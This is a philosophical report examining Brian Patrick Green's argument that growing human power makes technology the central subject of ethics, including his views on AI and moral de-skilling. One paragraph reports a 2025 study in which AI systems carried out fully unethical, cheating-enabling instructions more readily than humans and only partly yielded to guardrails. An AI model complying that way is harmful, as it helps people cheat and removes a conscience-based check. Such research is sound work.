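# Brian Patrick Green's argument that technology is now the most important subject for ethics

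## What did Brian Patrick Green claim, and where did the idea come from?

Brian Patrick Green is an American ethicist who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University, a Jesuit university in Silicon Valley. In 2014 he argued that science, technology and engineering had become the most important subjects for ethics because they had so greatly expanded what people can do. His underlying idea is that human power has grown faster than the moral judgment people need to use it well, a mismatch called the power-wisdom gap in this report. He has continued to make this case to engineering students, Catholic readers and the people who build artificial intelligence (AI).

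Green trained in science before he turned to ethics. He took a degree in genetics at the University of California, Davis, and worked there in molecular biology before deciding that lab work was not for him. He then joined Jesuit Volunteers International, which sent him to teach high school in the Marshall Islands, a nation of coral atolls in the Pacific, from 2001 to 2003. The United States had tested its largest nuclear weapons there after the Second World War. Green (2017), in *Risk*, describes whole islands turned into mile-wide craters, radiation sickness and birth defects among the islanders, and missile interceptors whose engines interrupted his class. The land averages less than six feet above a rising sea. He told the interviewer Charles Camosy in 2019 that he came to understand the meaning of all this slowly, and that it became clear only while he was earning his doctorate in ethics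 and social theory at the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Brian Green* page lists his work on three books with the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education. He also contributed to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, whose lead authors, Gaudet, Herzfeld and colleagues, belonged to a group of North American scholars that met at the invitation of the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture.

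### The claim of 2014

Green presented *Are science, technology, and engineering now the most important subjects for ethics?* (Green, 2014) in Chicago in May 2014, at an ethics symposium run by the IEEE, the international professional body for electrical and electronics engineers. In the abstract he answers "yes" and gives one reason, the "dramatic expansion of human power" that those fields have brought about. He therefore argues that ethicists must study science, technology and engineering, and must "re-evaluate how humans should act given our new power". He also argues that scientists, technologists and engineers must study ethics "with great diligence" and practise it in their own lives. He supports this second demand by noting that many engineering societies already profess the goal of putting the health, safety and welfare of the public first. He is asking for a certain kind of engineer,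 so a required course in ethics would not satisfy him.

Only the abstract of the seven-page paper is openly available, and it gives a conclusion and a reason without the steps between them. Green published fuller arguments from 2015 onward, but those belong to the later works, even though they would fit well here. The index entry for this paper lists "existential risk" as a keyword, so human extinction was probably already part of his case.

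"Most important subject" could mean the topic that ethicists most need to study, perhaps because they have neglected it, or the area of life where the most is at stake. It could also be a ranking of disciplines, with engineering above philosophy. The abstract refers to subjects "for ethics to study", so Green is ranking topics within ethics. But the reason he gives, expanded power, is about stakes, and high stakes do not by themselves show a need for more study, since ethicists might already understand a high-stakes subject well and be far behind on a minor one.

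Green did later argue that scholars had neglected technology, at least in his own field. Green (2017), in *The Catholic Church and Technological Progress*, finds Christian theology "remarkably uninterested" in it. His explanation is that ancient philosophers and theologians could ignore or look down on technology because human beings were weak, so not much depended on it. The same paper defines technology very broadly, as a means to an end, including mathematics and the scientific method as well as tools, structures and the skills to make and use them. Under that definition, the three subjects named in 2014 are nearly the same.

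Green's 2014 claim is consistent with his 2020 essay *Ethics Is More Important than Technology*, although the essay seems to reverse it. In 2014 he was comparing technology with the other subjects ethicists might study, whereas the essay compares a tool with the moral decision about its use. Green calls ethics "always the measure of technology" and gives the example of a hammer. Because a hammer amplifies a blow, it also amplifies the importance of choosing whether to hit a nail, a finger or another person, and he argues that this choice matters more than the hammer does.

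The two titles support each other. If every gain in power makes good choices matter more, ethicists have reason to pay most attention to whatever produces that power. Green had given Camosy (2017) an early form of this argument, saying that technology supplies better tools for getting what people want, which leaves the deeper question, "what should we want?" By the 2019 interview he was calling technology "the number one philosophical and theological question of our time", a larger claim than the one in the 2014 abstract because it ranks technology above every other question in two disciplines. He was more guarded about AI ethics, which he called one of the most important issues in the world.

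### A sentence for the classroom

Green's idea appears to have first been printed in August 2015, in his commentary on Pope Francis's encyclical, or teaching letter, *Laudato Si'*. In that commentary, *Pope Francis, the Encyclical Laudato Si, Ethics, and Existential Risk*, Green (2015) reports telling every class that "formerly human action was constrained by weakness" and that people, being more powerful now, must learn to be constrained by good judgment. People constrained by weakness do no harm because they lack the means, while those constrained by judgment have the means and choose not to use them.

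Two more versions followed in June 2017. In the paper on the Church and technology, Green added "our ethics" after "good judgment", which made clear what kind of judgment he meant. He illustrated the idea by noting that heads of state need counsel against murder and war, but babies don't, because they can't commit either. The magazine essay about the Marshall Islands presented the sentence to general readers and connected it to two terms that recur in his later work. As Green defines them, a global catastrophic risk threatens to devastate large areas of the Earth's surface, while an existential risk threatens human extinction. He counted at least ten natural sources of global catastrophic risk, including asteroids and supervolcanoes, and expected at least ten human-made ones in the near future. Many of the technologies behind the human-made risks are dual use, meaning that they can be used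 to help or harm.

In *Ethical Reflections on Artificial Intelligence*, Green (2018) added two adverbs to his argument, writing that people were once "involuntarily constrained by our weakness" and must now learn to be "voluntarily constrained by our ethics". The adverbs improve the sentence because they distinguish limits people choose from limits they don't. A Roman emperor who hated a distant enemy had to send an army by land or sea, and however mad he was, he could not incinerate his foes in minutes. He deserved no moral credit for that limit because he had not chosen it. A ruler who has nuclear warheads and leaves them in their silos is making a choice, and has to keep making it every day.

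The adverbs remain in the 2020 essay and in *What is Technology Ethics?*, an undated explainer adapted from a video, in which Green defines the field as "the application of ethical thinking to the practical concerns of technology". The explainer is slight, but it has the best account of how power produces moral questions. Doctors once didn't need criteria for brain death, because a patient whose brain had stopped working would soon die anyway. Once machines could keep the patient's blood and breath moving, somebody had to decide whether such a patient was alive. Similarly, before nuclear weapons existed, no one had to ask how to avoid a war that would destroy civilization.

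Green's citations go back only to 2015. The 2017 paper and the 2020 essay cite the 2015 commentary, and the 2018 paper cites the 2017 one. The idea in the 2014 abstract is plainly the same, but there is no good evidence that the wording is that old.

### Jonas and the new reach of action

The deepest source of Green's idea is the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas. Green cites Jonas's book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in English in 1984. Jonas had set out the core of its argument in a 1972 address, published as *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas 1973).

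Jonas begins by saying that earlier systems of ethics assumed that the human condition was fixed, that people could readily work out the human good from it, and that human action did not reach very far. Farmers ploughed and sailors fished, but the earth and sea renewed themselves, so dealings with nature (medicine aside) raised no moral question. Ethics concerned how people treated one another. In all its rules, from "Love thy neighbor" to Kant's demand that we treat others as ends, the person acting and the person affected share "a common present". Nobody was required to know the remote consequences of an action, or blamed for not knowing them.

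Modern technology breaks these assumptions. Its effects spread across the planet and into the distant future, they accumulate, and many are irreversible. People can now damage the whole biosphere, so they must answer for it. Jonas argues that because ethics is concerned with action, and the nature of human action has changed, ethics must change too. He thinks applying old rules to new cases is not enough. Justice, charity and honesty still hold between neighbours, he says, but a growing realm of collective action now overshadows these dealings, and the older ethics has no principles for that realm.

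Jonas's chief example is the existence of humanity. Every earlier moral theory could assume that there would be people. Now that human action might end humanity, ensuring that it continues has become a duty, which Jonas describes as the obligation to secure "the very premise of all obligation". He contrasts this duty with Kant's categorical imperative, which tells each person to act only on a principle that they could will as a universal law. Kant's test is for self-contradiction, and Jonas points out that the idea of humanity ending contains none. A person can consistently will a pleasant present even if it means there will be no future. Jonas therefore proposes a different imperative, one version of which is: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." It applies more to public policy than to private conduct. He concedes that logic alone cannot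 establish it, and thinks its ultimate ground "can only be metaphysical".

In his 2018 paper, Green adopts this duty, that humans should exist, as "the one truly categorical imperative", and shortens its defence to "No human; no ethics." He allows that some other material, free and rational creatures might do in place of humans. He argues that ethics cannot exist without such creatures, so survival is its paramount goal. Jonas worried about foundations and thought this step needed much more support, but Green drops that worry.

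Jonas also describes the gap between power and wisdom. Near the end of his essay, he calls for a new humility because of "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee" and to judge. He recommends restraint as the next best thing when wisdom is missing. But he admits that he is stuck, because modern science, which gave people these powers, has also eroded the grounds on which they might have justified norms for using them, and ethics can no longer rely on religion.

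### Whose power?

Green's sentence refers to "we" and "humankind" without specifying who holds the power. C. S. Lewis, the English scholar and Christian writer, addressed that question in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), where he remarked that humanity's supposed mastery of nature is really "a power exercised by some men over other men", with nature as the tool. Green quotes the line in 2015, in 2017 and again in the 2019 interview. In the 2015 commentary, he adds that most people are likelier to be among the "exercised-over" than the "exercisers-of". The Marshall Islanders are an obvious example, because the nuclear weapons that made humanity more powerful gave no power to the islanders who lived with the fallout.

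*Laudato Si'* connects this point to the one about judgment. In paragraph 104, Francis lists nuclear energy, biotechnology, information technology and knowledge of human DNA, and warns that they give those with the knowledge and money to use them "an impressive dominance over the whole of humanity". He adds that nothing ensures these people will use that power wisely. In paragraph 105, he says that people "stand naked and exposed" before their own increasing power, without an ethics, culture or spirituality able to set limits and teach self-restraint. In paragraph 136, he warns that technology cut off from ethics will not easily limit its own power. Green hears an echo of Jonas in paragraph 105, and the two texts at least share an image, since Jonas had written of shivering "in the nakedness of a nihilism". The encyclical came out a year after Green made his 2014 claim, so it cannot be the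 source. But it gave him papal backing, and he soon drew on it to argue that the Church has a duty to help prevent human self-destruction.

Green therefore inherited much of his position, and Jonas had already said, at greater length, nearly everything in Green's most quoted sentence. Green differs partly in his audience. Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy, whereas Green speaks to engineers in the classroom and wants, in the words of the 2017 paper, "morally better human beings". He also worries less than Jonas about where the norms will come from, because he works within a Catholic moral tradition that he thinks still supplies them. He is warmer toward technology too, and wants Christians to pursue it vigorously where it helps people. Green also added the claim that technology is the most important subject for ethics. Jonas argued that technology requires a new ethics, and Lewis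 and Francis argued that it puts some people at the mercy of others. Green's claim goes further and needs its own argument.

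## Does growing human power make technology the most important subject for ethics?

The reconstructed argument below takes its conclusion from Green's 2014 abstract and its premises from what he wrote between 2015 and 2020. He might word some of the steps differently.

1. Technology gives people options that they did not have before.
2. As a result, weakness no longer keeps people from doing the worst things they might want to do.
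3. Only ethics can show people which of their options are good.
4. Some of the new options could cause human extinction.
5. Without human beings, or creatures like them in the relevant ways, there would be no ethics, so ethics must put human survival first.
6. Therefore science, technology and engineering are now the most important subjects for ethics.

Green's examples fit the early steps. Life support gave doctors a new decision about brain death (step 1), the Roman emperor had no missiles (step 2), and owning a hammer does not determine what a person should hit (step 3).

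Ian Stoner is the only critic discussed below who argues against Green by name, in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species* (2024). The other named critics wrote about technology or extinction in general, and the unattributed objections are new to this report.

Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, although weakness prevented ruin on a planetary scale much better than it protected any particular people. Green points out that the Church has seen great civilizations collapse, including Rome and those of the Aztecs and Incas. Step 3 is nearly true by definition if "ethics" means reasoning about what is good, but ethics is not enough on its own. In his 2018 paper Green says that one must know the facts of a case before judging it, and a doctor deciding whether a patient is dead needs to know whether the brain can recover. This is a good reason for ethicists to study science,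 and Green could have developed it further.

### Does moral judgment lag behind?

Green also relies on the power-wisdom gap, which the six steps leave out. If judgment grew as fast as power, people would have dangerous options and would handle them well. He explained the gap in an interview with the Beatrice Institute. Scientists and engineers can build on the past, he said, because earlier results exist outside anyone's head, whereas moral knowledge "has to be learned, every single generation, over again". (The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu instead blame the moral psychology that humans evolved with.)

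This contrast between technical and moral learning is too sharp. Engineering students also have to learn calculus from scratch, and a good deal of moral learning is recorded in laws, treaties and professional codes. Green's 2017 history of the Church and technology supplies some of the best evidence. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council banned the use of the crossbow against fellow Christians, and the ban failed. But the idea that some weapons are immoral in themselves lasted, and governments wrote it into agreements on poison weapons in 1675, chemical weapons in 1925 and biological weapons in 1972. People born after 1925 have not had to work out for themselves that gas attacks are wrong. No state now defends slavery, which most societies once accepted. Green also acknowledges that nuclear stockpiles are smaller than they were during the Cold War.

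His point would be stronger if it started from how these achievements are maintained. People can use a telephone without understanding any physics, but a treaty works only while governments choose to keep it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Moral learning can be stored, but each generation still has to be willing to act on it.

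Moral progress can also be real but too slow. Seth Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, cites a risk analysis that estimates the chance of nuclear war at between 0.1% and 1% a year. If those odds stayed constant, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be between about 10% and 63%. A generation could be kinder and fairer than any before it and still have a nuclear war. Judgment has to constrain how people use their power every year, and most moral progress has not had to meet so strict a standard.

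The gap between power and wisdom is hard to measure because they have no common unit. A Los Angeles Review of Books interview about Toby Ord's book on existential risk offers a more measurable comparison, between the talent that goes into developing new technologies and the talent that goes into governing them. It suggests that a more mature humanity would make the two equal. Very little talent once went into governance. A philosopher writing for AI and Faith remembers giving a job talk on the ethics of nuclear power to an audience who could not see how it counted as philosophy. Green's own post in Silicon Valley is a sign that this has changed. His claim that ethics lags behind science is plausible for the few technologies where a single failure could be final, but it is unproven as a general law.

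### The hammer and its user

The hammer example suggests that tools are neutral and that only their users' choices matter morally. Green told the Beatrice Institute that a tool's purpose exists in human minds, not in the tool itself, and wrote in 2018 that AI, like any other technology, "will just give us more of what we already want". If tools are neutral, ethicists have little reason to study them and can keep studying choices, as they always have.

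The philosopher Shannon Vallor's work suggests what is wrong with this view. The Carnegie Council (2022) introduced Vallor as the leader of a small group of philosophers of technology who have taken up virtue ethics, which holds that ethics is mainly about developing character through practice and habit. If that is right, a device that changes what people practise every day also changes the people who will later decide how to use it. Green accepts at least one case of this, citing Vallor on moral de-skilling, the loss of moral ability when machines make the decisions.

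Technologies also change which choices people have. Green observes that people keep wood or kerosene for heating and cooking where the electricity supply is unreliable, but give up these backups where it is reliable. A city without backups can no longer choose to stop using its power grid.

The objection defeats the hammer example but not everything Green says about neutrality. In 2017 he placed technologies on a spectrum from good through neutral to bad, according to whether they make good or bad actions easier. In his explainer on technology ethics, he claims that a weapon damages the common good even if nobody ever uses it, because the money could have gone to something better. This is a poor argument, since it applies equally to any wasteful purchase. In a 2026 podcast episode from Comment, he discussed the "technocratic paradigm", a worldview that reduces people and nature to raw material,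 data and units of production. Someone who worries about this worldview thinks that technology changes its users.

Green's conclusion is stronger if he drops the hammer example. Ethicists then have to study technology because it affects both what people can do and what kind of people they become. But this weakens step 3, because the judgment that is supposed to govern technology is partly a product of it, so people can't simply assume that their judgment is independent of technology.

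### Is survival the first duty?

Green supports step 5 with "No human; no ethics", his short version of Jonas's imperative. In his textbook *Space Ethics* (2022), he uses the same idea against people who think humanity is so destructive that it deserves to die out. In a passage that Stoner quotes, Green writes that theirs is "an ethical argument for removing ethics from the universe", and so it contradicts itself.

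Stoner answers with a story about Bea, a space explorer who crashes on a distant planet and can never contact Earth again. The planet is home to the Rock Lobsters, who are gentle, creative and obviously intelligent but have no concept of obligation. Bea discovers that her brain waves are poisoning nearly all the native life, and that if she lives, thousands of species will be extinct within a decade. She tries every technical fix, and when they all fail, she stops eating and dies. She is the only moral agent on the planet and, for all she knows, the last human anywhere. Stoner argues that her choice is no more incoherent than that of a soldier who falls on a grenade to save friends.

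The story counts against the charge of self-contradiction. After Bea dies, nobody on the planet can reason about right and wrong, but the Rock Lobsters can still suffer or flourish, which is what she cared about. Green's slogan also has a simpler problem. "No players, no chess" is just as true, but the rules of chess do not require anyone to keep playing. Similarly, the fact that ethics needs ethical creatures does not show that such creatures must always exist. Jonas saw this difficulty, which is why he thought logic could not establish the duty.

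Stoner also claims, much less convincingly, that present-day humans are in Bea's position and should choose extinction by having no more children. Bea has run out of remedies, and Stoner thinks humans have too, or will never use the ones they have, noting that large animals seem to have died out wherever people arrived. But that record doesn't show that remedies are physically impossible, and Green's essay on risk lists some that people have barely begun to try, such as renewable energy and taking carbon dioxide out of the air.

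Green can therefore keep a weaker version of step 5. Extinction would be a terrible loss, both of the people who died and of everything they might have gone on to do. Preventing it deserves a very high priority, but he has not shown that it must come before everything else.

### Can any benefit justify a risk of extinction?

In 2020 Green discussed an old Latin maxim, *abusus non tollit usum*, or "abuse does not take away use". By this maxim, cooks may keep their knives even though robbers use knives too. Green accepts the maxim for smaller technologies but rejects it for those that threaten human existence, where "no finite benefit can justify risking an infinite loss". He credits this rule to a paper on synthetic biology that he wrote for a workshop in November 2014, six months after the conference talk. The abstract of Green (2016), in *Emerging Technologies, Catastrophic Risk, and Ethics*,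 also contrasts "great, but finite, benefits" with the infinite loss of extinction.

Suppose a new technology would save 10 million lives but carry a one-in-a-billion risk of human extinction. The expected loss is the probability of extinction multiplied by the size of the loss, which depends on whose lives we count.

| Who counts | Loss if humanity dies out | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion lives | 8 lives |
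| Future people on Earth as well | 10^16 lives | 10 million lives |
| Green's rule | Infinite | Infinite |

If only living people count, the gain from the technology far exceeds the expected loss. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) reports 10^16 as a low estimate of the number of future people if humanity stays on Earth, and counting that many people happens to make the gain and the expected loss equal. Green's rule forbids the technology, and would do so even if it saved a billion people or if the risk were a million times smaller.

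The middle row is less reliable than it looks because it assumes that humanity will otherwise last a very long time. If every future century instead brought a one-in-ten chance of extinction from some other cause, and 10 billion new lives if people survived it, the expected number of future lives would be 10 billion × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …), or 90 billion. The expected loss would then drop from 10 million lives to about 90. This is awkward for Green because the more likely people are to destroy themselves anyway, the fewer expected future lives any one technology can take away.

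Treating extinction as an infinite loss causes a worse problem when every option is risky. Baum asks readers to imagine that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but that without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. Most people who cared only about survival would build AGI. But 50% of an infinite loss and 60% of an infinite loss are both infinite, so Green's rule gives no reason to prefer either option. Such cases aren't rare, because doing nothing also carries some risk of extinction, at least from asteroids and supervolcanoes, and a technology might reduce one risk while adding another.

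Green could repair the rule by comparing the chances of extinction first and considering other benefits only to break a tie. This gives the sensible answer in Baum's case. But exact ties are so rare that other benefits would almost never count, and an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction would outweigh 10 million lives. Baum recounts that before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought the chance exceptionally small, recommended more work on the question, and went ahead. Under the repaired rule, they were wrong to go ahead if not testing would have reduced the chance of extinction even slightly, whatever the test might have achieved. Baum thinks the answer generally depends on the details of each technology. Yet he comes close to Green on cooling the planet with particles in the stratosphere, where he says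 abstaining may be best however unlikely the final disaster is.

Green's words allow a milder reading. Right after the sentence about infinite loss, he says that people should not risk extinction "for the sake of any small benefit", which is a different and much more reasonable claim. He adds that it may be reasonable to keep weapons of mass destruction for a while to maintain stability between states, although he wants states to give them up eventually. And in the 2016 abstract he asks people to develop risky technologies "with great care", which would be odd advice if no benefit could justify them. On this reading, a technology that might end humanity needs a very large benefit, a very small risk and no safer alternative. One that saves 10 million lives at a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction could pass. His limit on the Latin maxim is also mild, since he says only that abuse should "sometimes"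 take away use. This is the better view, but it means that people have to estimate and argue case by case, and the infinite loss no longer settles the question.

Other critics doubt that extinction should have such priority. Cremer and Kemp object that an influential approach to existential risk depends on adding up the happiness of vast numbers of possible future beings, a view that most people do not share. Much of this objection does not apply to Green, who uses "existential risk" to mean extinction and takes the duty to prevent it from Jonas. But Cremer and Kemp also warn that a small group's efforts to prevent catastrophe may do great harm, and this does apply to him. If extinction is an infinite loss, then any measure that makes it slightly less likely seems justified, including the totalitarian surveillance that he fears. Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks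 and disasters*, likewise finds moral problems with various measures to prevent extinction, and adds that some ways of sparing people illness and other personal disasters are fairly safe.

### War, poverty and justice

Even if survival did come first, step 6 would not follow. Rising stakes show that technology matters more than it did in the emperor's day. To show that it matters more than other subjects do now, Green has to compare it with them, and war is an obvious one to consider. Warheads are dangerous because states have quarrels, so those quarrels could be as important a subject for ethics as the warheads themselves.

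Green replies that technology multiplies all the other problems. In 2015 he argued that today's weapons have made war more dangerous and so "more important than ever to avoid". Lalitha Sundaram, in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, notes that scholars of existential risk treat science and technology as causes, risk multipliers and possible remedies, sometimes all at once. Technology can also multiply good. Green credits the agronomist Norman Borlaug's Green Revolution with vastly increasing the world's food supply. On justice, he draws on Lewis's remark that power over nature is really power over other people.

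The reply is correct, but the same multiplication applies to the value of peace. If a war would kill a million people, making it one percentage point less likely saves 10,000 lives on average. If new weapons mean that it would kill a billion, the same reduction saves 10 million. Those weapons would make peace a thousand times more valuable, which is a reason to study peace. Green partly admits this in his essay on risk, which places the harder problem "at the level of ethics and politics" and concludes that people are at fault, not their technologies. Poverty raises a similar difficulty. Many people still lack clean water, although engineers have known how to supply it for generations, and more study of pumps will not settle who ought to pay for them.

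Green could still defend ranking technology first by using his very broad definition of it, which covers any means to an end. War, farming and law would then all count as technology, which would come first because hardly any other subjects would be left. Few engineers would recognise this as a claim about their work. A more useful claim is that an ethicist who writes about war or poverty without understanding the technologies involved will get important things wrong. This supports what Green asked of ethicists in 2014, whether or not technology is the most important subject.

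## What does Green think AI does to human power and moral wisdom?

Green thinks AI widens the gap between human power and moral wisdom. It helps people get whatever they want, but it may also weaken their judgment about what to want, because they hand over decisions that used to give them practice. He set out both ideas in his 2018 paper and has returned to them in most of his later writing on AI.

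### More effective, for good or evil

People have always used their intelligence to find new ways of hurting each other, and Green expects them to use AI the same way. AI will do harm, he writes, "at the bidding of its human masters". He describes drone submarines that hunt crown-of-thorns starfish on the Great Barrier Reef and kill them by lethal injection. With different software, the drones could hunt other creatures, even people. Green writes that AI "simply makes us more effective at action, good or evil", and he calls it an existential risk because it is so powerful. He wants people to get better at controlling themselves before they become any more effective at "stupidity and evil".

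Green's argument needs another premise, because a tool that makes everyone more effective threatens humanity only if somebody is trying to do something that could kill everyone, or could do it by mistake. His paper does give an example of a mistake, in which a badly trained system misreads its data and reports a nuclear attack that isn't happening. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist, described a related danger at the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 webinar *Pope Leo XIV and Human Dignity in the Age of AI*. She worries less about the launch decision itself than about faked images and recordings reaching the people who have to make it quickly. Examples like these support calling AI an "existential risk" better than the general point about effectiveness does, because they show how the harm would happen.

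In his 2020 essay, Green objects that a prominent AI researcher's ambition to "solve everything" is morally neutral, since one could solve for "kill people" as easily as for "protect people". The researcher surely meant something kinder, so Green changes the goal to "solve everything good". He argues that once people can get whatever they want, they need a second-order desire to want the right things.

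The correction is right, but people still have to agree on what is good. In *A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, Green (2024) names five values AI should serve: survival, sustainability, sociality, education and truth-seeking. He takes them from Thomas Aquinas and thinks logic can prove them, because anyone who denies them denies the foundations of reason. Like "No human; no ethics", this argument does not explain how a need becomes a duty.

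Even if everyone accepted the list, they could still disagree about the facts. Green points out in the same essay that some people want to slow AI development and others want to speed it up, and that both groups think their way is better for human survival. He says it is unclear who is right, and that humanity is running the experiment without a control group, but he reads the Church's duty to protect humanity from self-destruction as favouring caution.

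AI also may not amplify all goals equally. In 2018 Green reported that DeepMind, Google's AI company, had cut the energy used for cooling Google's data centres by 40%. DeepMind had started by training its systems on games, on the theory that anything set up as a game can be won. Green wonders whether this might work for sanitation, politics or nuclear war. But politics has no neutral score comparable to a data centre's electricity use, because anyone who proposes one is already taking a side. If AI helps most where there is a score, it will make people much better at raising profits than at being just, even if they want both equally.

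Green's Roman emperor also depended on soldiers who might refuse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested something similar on a small scale by letting people delegate tasks to a machine when cheating would earn them more. People asked for more cheating when they could give the machine a general goal instead of exact instructions. Machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Guardrails written for the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. So AI may let the powerful act without people whose consciences could restrain them, a restraint that Green's contrast between weakness and judgment leaves out.

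### Losing practice at moral decisions

Green's argument about moral de-skilling begins with Aristotle, who held that prudence, the ability to judge well what to do in a particular case, comes from experience. Aristotle observed that young people can excel at geometry without being prudent, because prudence requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes time. Green gives the example of children, who may be kind and well behaved but still lack discernment. If experience comes from making decisions, people who leave their decisions to machines will get less of it, and Green follows Vallor in concluding that their moral skills may weaken. Green writes that AIs may be like children to us now, but they could become more like parents, making choices for adults who never get to mature.

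Green completed the argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, a later list of sixteen issues, where he warns that people may stunt their moral development "precisely at the time when our power has become greatest". He compares them with airline pilots, who choose to take off and land by hand so that they don't lose the ability. The two effects of AI would then make each other worse, because people would need more judgment as their power grew but would have less of it.

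The weakest step in Green's argument is the assumption that AI leaves people with fewer moral decisions to make. His own example of life support, which gave doctors a new decision, suggests the opposite. AI creates decisions too, such as whether a parent should let a lonely child have a chatbot for a friend. People could lose practice at old kinds of moral decision while getting plenty at new ones. Practice also isn't enough by itself, because somebody can make moral decisions for forty years and keep repeating the same mistakes, especially if nobody points them out.

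Some evidence from medicine suggests that people can lose skills quickly. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

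Even if AI caused the whole decline, finding adenomas is mainly a matter of attention and recognition, and a laboratory can check the result. Deciding whether to tell a frightened patient the whole truth is a different kind of task, because no laboratory test can settle it. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which Scherz and Green (2025) wrote with eleven other scholars, draws this distinction for pilots. Flying well matters morally because passengers' lives depend on it, but it is a technical skill and not itself a virtue. The same is true of endoscopy. The Polish study therefore makes it more plausible that moral judgment could fade with disuse, but it does not show that this happens.

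Research on moral advice shows why people might be tempted to stop using their own judgment. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated ethical advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from the New York Times column The Ethicist. Neither this study nor the one on cheating tracked whether people's own judgment got worse over time.

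If AI's advice were better than people's own judgment, it would be harder to object to people relying on it. The abstract of a 2024 Georgia Tech talk, *A Deskilling Dilemma for Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, raises the possibility that AI will come to outperform people at many tasks, including ethical decisions. A patient whose doctor has become worse at spotting adenomas may still be better off if the AI is always available. Green can reply that people need judgment of their own to tell whether the AI's advice is good, and to cope when it fails. This reply is strong as long as people have to supervise AI, which is the situation he worries about most.

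Green also suggests that AI could make people better at ethics. Students might use virtual reality to practise moral decisions in hundreds of historical and fictional cases. He mentions that Ke Jie, the world champion at the board game Go, decided to learn from DeepMind's program AlphaGo after losing to it. Green wonders whether AI might one day teach theology and ethics in the same way. But he doubts that AI would do better than existing moral education, which already has many problems.

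The suggestion deserves more attention than he gives it. Simulated cases could give students the experience of particulars that Aristotle thought young people lacked, and let them make terrible decisions without hurting anyone. But the rules of Go determine who wins, whereas an ethics tutor would need another source for its standard of a good answer. A student who learned to give the answers the tutor rewarded might be practising obedience. An AI that asked hard questions and left the student to answer them would fit Green's purpose better.

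### Satisfied desires and distorted ones

Green's 2018 paper ends with a worry about people who get everything they want. Most people once had little of what they wanted, he writes, and now they have a firehose of food, entertainment, pornography, drugs and "gamified feelings of accomplishment". AI will increase the flow. He asks what will be left of people once technology has satisfied, or perhaps distorted or replaced, their desires. Satisfied and distorted desires are different problems. Someone who gets everything they want may find that it wasn't worth having and learn from the disappointment, but that is harder if a company keeps supplying the next thing to want.

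Green gave distortion much more importance in March 2025, when he distinguished de-skilling from dependency in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom*. When AI does something no human could do, such as processing enormous amounts of data, nobody loses a skill, but people come to depend on the machine. He imagines a world in which de-skilling and dependency have both gone as far as they can. People choose their goals and AI does everything else, so they cannot fulfil their wants alone. He calls such people "enslaved masters", drawing on Alexandre Kojève's reading of Hegel, in which the master depends on the slave who does the work.

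Green later argues that even people's goals stop being their own, because surveillance, recommendations and addictive products shape what they want. This is hard to reconcile with his 2018 claim that AI just gives people more of what they already want, and the later view is better.

In the 2025 essay, Green also argues from dignity. He says a life in the care of AI "nannies" might be pleasant but would not be dignified, and that people who chose it without understanding what they were giving up would need others to stop them. This is his answer to anyone who thinks de-skilling is harmless if the machines decide well. As a general rule, the argument goes too far, because people often give up choices sensibly, as when they let a pharmacist measure out their medicine.

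It also conflicts with Green's Future of Life Institute essay from a year earlier, in which he wanted AI to monitor and limit unsustainable activities and to reduce or redirect the worst antisocial behaviour. A machine that does this for people takes over some of the self-restraint he wants them to learn. If it simply prevents them from doing harm, they are again constrained by something like weakness.

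*Reclaiming Human Agency* takes a calmer view of de-skilling, though it has thirteen authors, so not all its views can be attributed to Green. Scherz, Green and their colleagues regard de-skilling as neither good nor bad in itself. Few people regret that metalworking replaced the skill of making flint tools, and in Plato's *Phaedrus* Socrates worries about the effects of writing. The authors would have little concern about letting machines tighten bolts on an assembly line, but would be much more careful about mental arithmetic. They would never completely hand over work that calls for judgment, empathy or practical wisdom, because there de-skilling becomes "de-virtuing".

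The book also describes "relative deskilling", in which people's skills stay the same or even improve but the world grows complex faster. This describes the power-wisdom gap well, because it doesn't require anyone to be less wise than their grandparents. The authors think AI can help here. Satellites scan the Earth's whole land surface every day, and AI can pick out the changes that people should look at. But that example concerns technical skill, and better satellite analysis won't determine whose farmland a government should protect.

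In an interview published in *What Makes Us Human in the Age of AI?* (Straus, 2026), Green told Straus that the project's central question was whether people will make choices in the future or AI will make them all. He expects AI to become "superhumanly manipulative" at some point, and warns that people who spend their time among bots on social media can end up repeating what the bots say.

### Pope Leo's encyclical

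In May 2026, Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) set out the Church's teaching on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". On a panel at Santa Clara the next day, Green said, "This is the lion's roar" (Calande, 2026, *Are we building Babel or Jerusalem?*). He explained that in the encyclical the biblical image of Babel stands for a uniform, totalitarian future in which technology exploits everyone in the same way, and Jerusalem for a varied city that people build together. He understood Leo to be rejecting a future in which artificial general intelligence replaces people.

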